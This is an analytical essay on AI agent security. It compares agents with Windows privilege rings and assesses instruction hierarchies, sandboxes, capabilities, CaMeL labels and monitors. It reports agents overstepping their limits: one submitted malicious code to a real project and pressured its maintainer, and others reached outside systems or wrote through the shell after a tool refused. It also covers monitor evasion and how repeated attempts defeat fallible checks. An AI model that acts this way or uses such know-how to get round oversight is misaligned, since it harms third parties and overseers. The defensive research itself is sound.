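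The total of 65 also gives every mechanism equal weight, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege level. It covers only the inside of the agent, and Windows may limit the memory of the agent's processes even if the agent sets no limits for its own tasks. The count is good evidence that agents do little to separate their own parts, but it does not measure how exposed the computer is.

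### Grading the defences

The same criteria can grade the defences that people have proposed for agents. Li and colleagues did this for 11 kinds, of which these are the most relevant:

| Defence | Cannot be bypassed | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model's instructions | No | No | No |
| Marks around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Privilege levels trained into the model | Partly | No | No |
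| Code that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a formal policy language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three defences act through the model's input. Their rules can be bypassed because the model may fail to follow them. The text that the rules are supposed to control can also override them, because it reaches the model alongside them. No one can verify that the rules will work, because their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour people cannot yet predict by inspecting it.

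The other four run as ordinary software between the model's request and its effect. They can work regardless of what the model outputs, but only on the routes they cover.

The full marks for the sandbox are generous because Li and colleagues ask only whether someone can check the policy in advance, and a short list of permitted folders passes easily. Anderson's test covers everything that enforces the policy, and a Windows sandbox fails it because the kernel and drivers beneath it are too large to verify. Li and colleagues cite seL4, a small kernel, as evidence that a real system can pass Anderson's test, but few people run their agents on it.

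### Privilege levels trained into the model

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had already used the comparison with rings to argue for a different remedy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They observed that language models handled every instruction as if it were in kernel mode, so a sentence on a web page could carry as much weight as the developer's own rules. They proposed training the model to rank its sources, with the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and the output of tools last.

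The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher ones. Suppose a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars. If a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. If the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore or refuse the demand.

Wallace and colleagues built training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts, and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request together. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

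"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to give priority to instructions from more privileged sources, and compares the result with a version trained similarly but without hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to resist specific attacks. The model kept its ordinary abilities but became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

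People who favour this approach have a good reason for working inside the model. A kernel can block a file operation, but it cannot distinguish a customer's acceptable request to use Spanish from an unacceptable request for a one-dollar car. Even Zou and colleagues, who want enforcement outside the model, point out that a prompt injection in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. Training can change what the model decides to request. Wallace and colleagues presented training as a complement to outside safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action, and said their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

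Later researchers have refined the ranking. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares ways to show the model the rank of each piece of text. Developers can put special markers around a passage, add a learned signal to every token, or use the paper's method, which carries the signal in the model's internal representations. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, on instructions with numbered privilege levels, where a lower number means more privilege, as with x86 rings. Both the numbers and the rule for interpreting them are text in the prompt.

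Li and colleagues argue that no amount of training removes the weakness of putting rules and untrusted text in one input. Their objection covers two problems. Untrusted text can be disguised as higher-ranked instructions, and the model can ignore the ranking even when the text is labeled correctly. Newer methods help more with the disguised text.

Windows programs cannot forge their privilege level because the processor keeps it in bits they cannot write. A harness can provide similar protection by attaching a privilege rank to each token as a separate signal. A web page that imitated the wording of a system message would then not acquire its rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) stresses that the harness still has to assign the ranks correctly, because models trained to rank their sources give more influence to any text labeled as privileged, even by mistake.

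The second problem remains even when every label is right. When code running at privilege level 3 tries to write to a supervisor page, the processor always blocks it. A model has only learned from examples to give low-ranked instructions less weight. This training is useful because the model obeys hostile web pages less often, so fewer bad requests reach the outer checks. But if the aim is to keep an agent from rewriting its own permission settings, making attempts rarer is no substitute for storing those settings in a file its account cannot write to.

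### A test with the agent as the adversary

Jing measured how much protection each approach gives on a Windows 11 computer, starting with instructions alone. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, received the same instruction to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. They then judged 150 cases five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only about 50% to 70% of cases.

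These figures make the models look worse than they were. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request, but the instructions told the models to ask for approval. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra permitted 100% of dangerous operations, although it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls, including harmless ones. The test shows that instructions fail when nobody independent answers these requests, but it is weaker evidence about an agent with an attentive supervisor.

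Jing then tested a system that puts four parts between the agent and Windows. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks for approval. An executor carries out permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The adversary is the agent itself or an attacker who controls it. It may output any command, disguise a dangerous one, change a file after approval or try to reuse an approval. It cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log, because they are outside the area it can write to.

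The 313 test cases consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to abuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight variants of the system, ranging from one with no protection to one with all of its protections. The attack rates below come from the disguised operations, except for five that Windows could not have run anyway.

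| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture, without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus a check for changed files | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus the operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The file check made no difference to disguised commands because it guards against a different attack, in which an agent can get approval for a harmless script and then change it before it runs. The NT kernel prevents a similar attack by copying an argument before checking it. Jing's executor confirms that the file still contains exactly the bytes that the gate approved. This check raised the share of blocked approval attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%.

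The final fall, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox. The gate reads a command as text, but the same file can be named in many ways or reached through a different program. The sandbox applies its limits when a process tries to use the file, after Windows has resolved the name to a particular file. Jing writes that crediting the whole improvement to the new architecture would overstate what it does. The sandbox result is the most useful one in the study for judging the comparison with Windows, because the operating system itself enforced the protection that caught what the gate missed.

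The complete system refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%, because they needed to write in places that the sandbox did not allow. The gate had approved all six.

Jing's gate and its supporting code are 1,635 lines of Python with 17 policy rules, which is small compared with anything Anderson examined, but tests still found four defects that design review had missed. One let the agent use an approval more than once. Another made the log lose almost a tenth of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and more with more writers. Jing fixed both, but they show that a control out of the agent's reach can still be faulty.

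The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks because Jing predicted the outcomes with a model of the sandbox instead of running every case in the real one. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands for real, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The two rates are close, but the model had predicted that five entirely different commands would succeed.

One of those five was a real escape. The sandbox blocked writing outside the agent's working folder but let the agent delete a file on another disk volume. Three of the others deleted files inside the working folder, where the agent had permission to delete.

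A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Jing ran each of 88 commands with the sandbox on and off. Turning it off allowed 45 commands that it had blocked and caused no new blocks.

Jing used one machine and one version of Windows, so the benchmark cannot show how the results would carry over to other computers. It also cannot rank the protections, because the variants added them in a fixed order and the sandbox was tested only on actions that the earlier checks had let through. Most importantly, each of the 313 cases starts with an action chosen in advance, and the main test records whether the system would permit it. A capable agent might respond to a refusal by trying something else. In one of Jing's unattended runs, the agent responded to a refusal by asking for wider access. The system denied the request because nobody was there to approve it, and Jing did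 not test what happens when somebody is.

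## The case that harm passes through permitted requests

Three of the disguised commands that got through Jing's sandbox deleted files that the agent had permission to delete, so no boundary failed. Sceptics of the comparison with Windows expect most harm from agents to come from permitted actions like these. A kernel checks whether a caller may do something, but it has no record of what the user wanted, so it can't check whether the caller should do it.

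Removing permissions limits the harm an agent can do, but the agent must keep the ones its job requires. To answer Alice's mail, for example, an agent must be able to read her mail and send messages for her, so it can also send the wrong message to the wrong person. Even a flawless boundary would not prevent harm done with those permissions.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design mainly by engineers at the Chinese internet company Tencent, traces the problem to a mismatch between the tasks users authorise and the files, network connections and processes that operating systems hand out. If a user asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary, the agent's process can often read files in general, use the network and start other programs. Each of these abilities is harmless alone, but together they let a hijacked agent send confidential data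 out of the company through a series of approved calls.

### Two permitted calls and a leak

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source library that checks an agent's tool calls against rules before they run. In its documentation, *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a policy that allows an agent to use two tools, one that reads a database and one that posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. If the agent reads the customer list and posts it to a public channel, the toolkit allows both calls.

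Suppose Alice in sales asks her agent for a summary of last month's orders for her team's channel. If the agent posts the full customer list to a channel the whole company can read, nothing else stops the leak.

| Check | When the agent reads the database | When the agent posts the message |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit policy | This tool is on the allowed list | This tool is on the allowed list |
| Windows kernel | A process with Alice's token is using the network | A process with Alice's token is using the network |
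| Database server | Alice's account may read customer records | Plays no part |
| Chat service | Plays no part | Alice's account may post in this channel |

All four checks give the right result. The second call is a leak because its text came from the result of the first, and none of the checks has that information. The kernel usually can't even read the message, because programs encrypt such traffic in ring 3 before passing it to the kernel.

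Microsoft suggests some partial remedies. The toolkit can search outgoing text for patterns such as personal data formats, which would catch a list of phone numbers but probably not a sentence saying which customers are behind on their payments. It can also cap the number of tool calls, but only a cap of one call would stop this leak. In a second example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document with a search tool and posts a summary of it. The summary may share no wording with the original, so a pattern search would have even less to match.

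Microsoft says it is building rules that evaluate sequences of actions. A rule against posting anything after reading the database would stop the leak, but it would also stop the summary Alice asked for, which uses the same two tools in the same order. The toolkit's log would not flag the leak afterwards either. It records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, so an investigator would find two approvals.

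### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

The agent may have posted the list by mistake, or because someone had typed an instruction to do so into the notes field of a customer's record. The second case is a prompt injection. Li and colleagues describe it as an example of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

The textbook example of a confused deputy is a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler, a program that translates code, is allowed to write to the billing file because it records each customer's usage there. Customers are not allowed to write to that file, but they can tell the compiler where to put its output. If a customer names the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrites the bills.

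Windows NT has a good defence against this, called impersonation. A service can take on its caller's token while it handles a request, so that the kernel checks the caller's permissions instead of the service's. Intel's remedy for references to privileged segments follows the same idea, with each reference carrying a mark of the caller's privilege level. Both work because the request comes from a process whose identity the system knows.

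A sentence in a model's context has no Windows access token. The stranger who wrote the note never logged on to Alice's computer, so the agent has no stranger's identity to take on. The harness can't determine whether a tool call resulted from Alice's request or the note, and often it resulted from both. Windows therefore checks the agent's access token, which allows it to post.

Running the agent under a separate account protects Alice's other files but doesn't solve this problem, because any account that can do the job must be able to read the orders and post to the channel. The token can't be used to detect the injection because it records whose process is making a request, not who originated the request.

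### A test with the internet switched on

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody has tricked it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

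In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

UK AISI states that no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. It had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same conditions and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anyone may open an account on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and propose a change to public code. The central step of the attack was therefore an ordinary request, and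 the last barrier was a person who had to approve it.

The incident is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears. The agent did cross other people's limits, since it got round some of GitHub's network restrictions and GitHub confirmed that some of its actions broke the site's terms of service. The permission was also much wider than the task needed, because the agents had to download tools but did not have to publish anything. An ordinary boundary, such as a network rule that allowed downloads from a few sites and blocked posting, would probably have prevented the worst of the harm. UK AISI has since begun building finer network controls into these tests.

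Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four clearer breaches, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. The tests therefore lacked their outer boundary, and the outside systems' own defences then failed.

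In UK AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the model can judge whether an action is right when a kernel can't. They replayed the incident in simulation from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. In each replay, they inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

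After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

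An instruction in a summary may influence a model less than one in its standing instructions, and faults in the original test may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. Even so, a model that judges an action correctly when questioned may still carry it out. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

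### Five problems that may not be new

Li and colleagues identify five problems and argue that no operating-system defence against them transfers directly to agents, because an agent lacks something the defence relies on. Most of these problems existed before agents did.

An agent writes its own audit log, a job that Windows gives to its security system. But ordinary programs have always written their own logs too, and an intruder with administrator rights can often erase the system's log. Administrators therefore send each entry to another machine immediately. The same would work for an agent's tool calls, as long as the agent cannot write to the other machine or interfere with the sending.

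Agents also accept forged entries in a saved session. For decades, attackers have exploited programs that reload saved data without checking it. The usual remedy is a cryptographic signature, which a harness could add with a key that the agent can't read or use. But a signature proves only that the harness saved the session, and the harness would also sign a transcript that already contained a hostile web page.

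The third problem is the lack of a trusted clock. An agent learns the date from text, and a false date could make an expired certificate look valid or a ban on new software releases look finished. Li and colleagues tested this on the three coding agents. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because a model that can check the computer's clock does so. But the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. Li and colleagues propose that the harness supply the time through a channel the model can't override, much as Windows lets only privileged accounts change the system clock.

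Providers charge for the tokens of text that a model processes, so an attacker who keeps an agent busy also runs up its owner's bill. Li and colleagues say that no operating-system limit covers such a loss. But users of shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s paid for processor time, and people who rent cloud servers face the same risk today. A spending cap that the provider enforces would limit the loss.

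Errors that arrive as text are the part of this problem most likely to be new with AI agents. When a word processor fails to open a file, Windows returns a number from a fixed list, and a programmer has already decided how the word processor will respond. When an agent's command fails, the model's next step depends on the message it reads, so whoever controls the message can influence that step. The harness could replace messages with numbers, but an agent repairing a program needs the full message to find the fault.

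The log, the signing key, the clock and the spending cap all need to be kept where the agent can't change them. Li and colleagues allow for this when they write that a defence can transfer once someone restores the property it relies on. That remedy does not work for error messages, because the agent has to read them to do its job, and the same is true of most text that can carry a prompt injection.

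### Capabilities

One way to protect a confused deputy is to control access with capabilities instead of identity. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler's customer would have to hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they can't trick the compiler into writing output there. The compiler has one, but uses it only for billing.

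NT's handles resemble capabilities. But any program with Alice's token can ask for a new handle to anything she is allowed to open, so its existing handles don't limit what it can reach. In a pure capability system, a program can use only the capabilities it started with or later received.

Alice could give her agent one capability to read last month's orders and another to post to the sales channel. The model might still follow the note in the customer's record and try to post to the public channel, but the agent would have no means of doing so. Capabilities can also expire when the task ends, which Microsoft's toolkit does not provide for credentials. An agent that receives an email key for one task keeps it during the next, so an attacker who hijacks the agent during the second task gets email access that the task didn't need.

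Zhao and colleagues build their design around this idea. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing what it will read, which tools it will use and where it will send the results. The system then creates only the matching interfaces. An agent whose manifest does not mention the network has no network function to call. Passwords and keys stay in a separate gateway that acts on the agent's behalf.

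If a manifest lists more access than the agent needs and whoever approves it doesn't notice, the agent still gets that access. Narrow capabilities can also do harm in combination. If last month's orders include home addresses and the sales channel includes outside contractors, Alice's agent can leak the addresses using only the two capabilities she gave it. Zhao and colleagues therefore also label data and set rules for which data may reach which destination.

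### CaMeL and labels on data

Controlling where data may go by means of labels is called information-flow control. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, explain how it combines labels with a division of work between two models:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python. It does not read the emails or web pages that the task involves.
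2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

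In one of their examples, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address, and emails Bob about a meeting at three. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never receives it. It could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent that, but the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, so the policy can block the email.

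The same method can stop the leak of the customer list. The list would carry a label naming the sales team as its readers, and any text derived from it would keep that restriction. A policy could then compare those readers with the members of the channel. It would allow a post to the sales channel and block one to the public channel, whether that post came from a stranger's note or the agent's own mistake. A sandbox cannot make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

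Li and colleagues graded defences by Anderson's criteria and gave this family full marks for being hard to bypass and hard to tamper with, but only partial marks for being verifiable.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. It can handle "send Bob the report" more easily than "do what Bob asks in his email". The quarantined model reads Bob's email but can't act on it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes this restriction. Its system, ELBA, lets a model call tools after reading untrusted text, and uses labels to limit which calls it can make.

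The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on the workplace-chat section of AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with prompt injections. The section's 21 tasks and five attacks make 105 combinations. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks a system completes, and security is the share of attacks it resists. Both figures are necessary because an agent that refused every request would have perfect security. Labels account for only part of the lost utility, since ELBA failed some ordinary tasks even without policies, mostly because the model refused to do them.

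CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time. They can't easily express a rule that an agent must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of every step and branch it could take, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. This is their rule for payments:

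AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step on every path". Under the rule, whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. This comes closer to the proof Anderson demanded than any number of trial attacks would, although the proof covers only the plan, not the models. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

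### What labels cannot judge

A label records where a value came from and who may read it, but not whether it is true. A hostile message could make the quarantined model report the wrong time for a meeting. Alice is allowed to read that value, so no policy on who can read it would stop it from reaching her.

Someone also has to set the labels. If nobody marks the customer list as restricted, the agent may post it anywhere. Restricted data sometimes has to leave, for instance when Alice sends invoices to an outside accountant. The system then needs a way to make exceptions, and whoever approves one has to decide whether the data should go, which the labels were supposed to settle.

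CaMeL and its successors mainly defend against text from strangers, and they trust the model that writes the plan much more. Nikolaou and colleagues label any text that this model writes directly into the plan as trusted, the highest of their four grades. If the model behaved as Mythos 5 did, the malicious code it wrote into the plan would carry that label. A policy or a network rule could still forbid the agent to submit code to outside projects. But if submitting code to them were the agent's job, a genuine repair and a hidden back door would carry the same labels.

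## The case that a learned policy is unlike an ordinary program

Capabilities and labels narrow what an agent can do with the permissions it has. Another objection to the comparison with Windows is that an agent may try something else when the system refuses a request, whereas a word processor responds as its programmers decided in advance. The agent's behaviour is a learned policy, meaning that it came from training and no programmer wrote out what the agent should do next.

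People who raise this objection think the difference undermines much of the comparison. When one route fails, an agent can switch tools or write a new program within the same task. Its training may have rewarded this, since an agent that gets past obstacles finishes more tasks. Unlike a word processor, it can also try to persuade the people who control its access. It can explain why it needs access, ask again in other words or, as Mythos 5 did in the July 2026 UK test, pressure someone to agree.

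Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. AI companies moved quickly to tighten security after agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. But according to Verma, people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

Defenders of the comparison reply that operating systems have always had opponents who adapt. Malware authors study each refusal, change their code and try again, and they trick people into granting permissions that their programs lack. None of this weakens an access check. When code in ring 3 tries to write to a supervisor page, the processor compares the same two values every time and blocks the millionth attempt just as it blocked the first.

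The reply is right about the check, but it leaves out differences in speed and setting. Most malware follows a plan that its author fixed in advance and may need days to revise. An agent can revise its plan in seconds, and it does so in the middle of a job that Alice wants done, so she can't simply delete it the way security software deletes a virus.

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate what the boundary enforces, whoever or whatever makes the request, from what the policy tends to attempt. Both sides can be right, because sceptics mostly have evidence about what the policy attempts, while defenders mostly have arguments about what the boundary enforces.

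### Scripted runs and real-model runs

Li and colleagues built this separation into their tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In a scripted run, a script issues the product's own tool calls in place of the model, to test whether the harness would block an action if a model attempted it. In a real-model run, the model decides how to carry out the task, which shows whether the action happens in practice.

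Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. All three products used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the researchers repeated each real-model test five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container afterwards, because tool output can be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it, since otherwise a run in which the agent never tried could be mistaken for a successful block.

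In one test, the agent's task was to write a harmless marker file outside its working folder. In the scripted runs, Gemini CLI's file tool refused the write, but a shell command could write the file. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

This is the behaviour the sceptics describe, and it happened without any hostile instruction. But writing the file was the task, so the agent was doing what the user had asked. A refusal from one tool may also look more like a fault than a prohibition, and the model might have behaved differently if someone had told it that the folder was off limits. Still, the test shows that a check on one route gave no protection when the model had a reason to get through and another route was open.

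The network test asked for a page from an internal host, a machine on the private network.

| Product | Could a scripted shell command reach the host? | Real-model runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 0 of 5 |

The shell route was open in all three products, but in Claude Code the model never tried to reach the host. The last column therefore doesn't show that Claude Code had a boundary that Codex CLI lacked. Since the model was the same, Li and colleagues think the difference probably came from what each product gave it, such as standing instructions, tools and tool descriptions. For example, Codex CLI has no built-in tool for fetching pages, so the model used the shell. They did not test these explanations separately.

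Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. By the Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of trials, five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, one out of five with a rate from about 4% to 62%, and none out of five with a rate from zero to 43%. Codex CLI and Claude Code therefore probably differ on this task, but Gemini CLI could be close to either. Repeating one task five times also gives little evidence about other tasks.

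A similar split appeared when the researchers asked agents to read a secret, such as a password, that belonged to another of the user's processes. The scripted runs could read it under every harness. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent printed the secret in all five runs and Claude Code's in four, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the model, not the harness. That is true insofar as nothing blocked the reading, but all three agents used the same model, so their instructions or tools may well have influenced whether they printed the secret.

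A policy's habits can also make up for a missing check. Suppose a colleague edits a file after an agent has read it but before the agent writes to it. In scripted runs, a shell write destroyed the colleague's edit under all three products. In all 99 valid runs with a real model, the edit survived because the model read the file again or added its text at the end. Alice benefits from this habit, but a new model or a change to the standing instructions could remove it even if the permissions stay the same.

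### Repeated attempts

An agent that keeps trying threatens some controls more than others. Many controls on agents depend on judgement. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor will sometimes make mistakes, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

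Suppose a monitor misses a forbidden action with probability p. It catches one attempt with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, it catches all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gets past is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The figures below are illustrations of the formula, not measurements of any monitor.

| Attempts (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
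|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a monitor catches 99% of forbidden actions, an agent that makes 69 attempts is more likely than not to get at least one through. The attempts can also come from many different agents. A company that runs a thousand sessions a day reaches the bottom row of the table if each session includes one attempt.

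For a given request and given settings, the processor's memory check either allows the access or blocks it, so p is 0 or 1 and the formula does not describe the check. If p is 0, repeating the same request will never succeed.

Persistence can still help the agent if the kernel contains a flaw. A request that reaches the flaw may succeed every time, while the others always fail, so the agent needs to vary its requests more than repeat them. AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers, so such a search is a serious possibility. Some flaws depend on timing, as when another thread changes a file name after the kernel checks it but before the kernel uses it. The same request may then fail many times before it succeeds, and the formula is again a reasonable approximation.

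Even for a monitor, the assumption of independence can fail in either direction. If the monitor judges the same request the same way every time, an agent that sends one request a hundred times has a 1% chance of success instead of 63.4%. Real monitors probably fall between these two cases, since the models in Jing's test often changed their answers when they judged the same case again.

The agent may also learn from being refused, so that each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. Ten attempts with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance of at least one success. If the chance instead rises by one percentage point each time, from 1% on the first attempt to 10% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success is 43.5%.

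Some monitors give the agent information it can learn from. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Claude Code's monitor refused an action on a harmless test file and told the agent that it could try another tool. Codex CLI's reviewer receives the agent's justification for an action along with the action, so the agent can try to persuade the reviewer. Li and colleagues did not look for arguments that would get a harmful action approved, so their results don't show how well such arguments would work.

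More capable models may raise p as well as n. AISI reported in December 2026 that when models were told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

An operator can limit the number of attempts. If the harness stops the agent the first time the monitor catches it, the agent succeeds only if the monitor misses its first attempt, so its chance of success stays at 1%. Stopping it after the third detection raises the chance to about 3%. Such a limit matters much more with a fallible monitor than for memory accesses in Windows, where it isn't necessary because the processor's check doesn't become less reliable with use.

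But stopping at the first alarm also stops harmless work. Claude Code's monitor refused one of the 15 harmless actions it reviewed. If that rate held and the errors were independent, a session of 15 harmless actions would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. One refusal is far too little for a firm estimate, but it shows why operators are tempted to let an agent continue after a refusal.

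### The computability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make a more sweeping argument from the theory of computation in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They conclude that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating the program to find out what it will do, which they consider impossible in theory and in practice.

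The argument builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish. The argument about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation and build a new program that runs the calculation and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
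3. The new program does harm exactly when the calculation finishes. The checker's answer about harm therefore reveals whether the calculation finishes.
4. The checker could do this for every calculation, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

The reasoning is valid, but it has little to do with superintelligence. The program in the second step needs no intelligence, so the same proof applies to the ordinary software that Windows has run since 1993. Windows keeps that software out of the kernel's memory even though nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary program will ever do harm.

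It can do this because the processor enforces a ring boundary when a program tries to access a page, by comparing the current privilege level with a flag. This doesn't require the impossible task of predicting what the program will eventually do. A file check is longer, but it too compares a token with a finite list and then stops. If the program in the proof calculates for a year before trying to overwrite the kernel, the processor blocks the write at the end of that year.

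The theorem also leaves room for cautious checkers. It rules out one that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that refuses some harmless programs to be safe. The model checker that Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL works this way, since it may reject a safe plan. A rule that blocks all network access is simpler still, and nobody has to solve the halting problem to enforce it. (A real computer also has finite memory, which makes its halting problem solvable in principle, though checking every possible state would take far too long to be of any use.)

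Alfonseca and colleagues do have a good argument against a different hope, that a monitor can always predict from any agent's plan whether it will cause harm. Containment in their sense requires much more than a security boundary in Microsoft's sense. A kernel that stops an agent from rewriting its permission file has enforced its boundary, even if the agent does harm with the permissions the file grants.

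### What training rewards

Researchers have to measure what a policy tends to attempt, because no theorem can settle it. The sceptics' claim about training is partly about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model learns to get past whatever keeps it from a good score, it may try to get past a boundary too.

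*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested a related tendency, reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, a monitor that watches an agent at work also counts as a grader.

A model can be reward-seeking without reward-hacking, which means earning a high score through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat to make its code pass the tests but does not because it expects a grader to catch it. Such a model might cheat if it believed nobody was checking.

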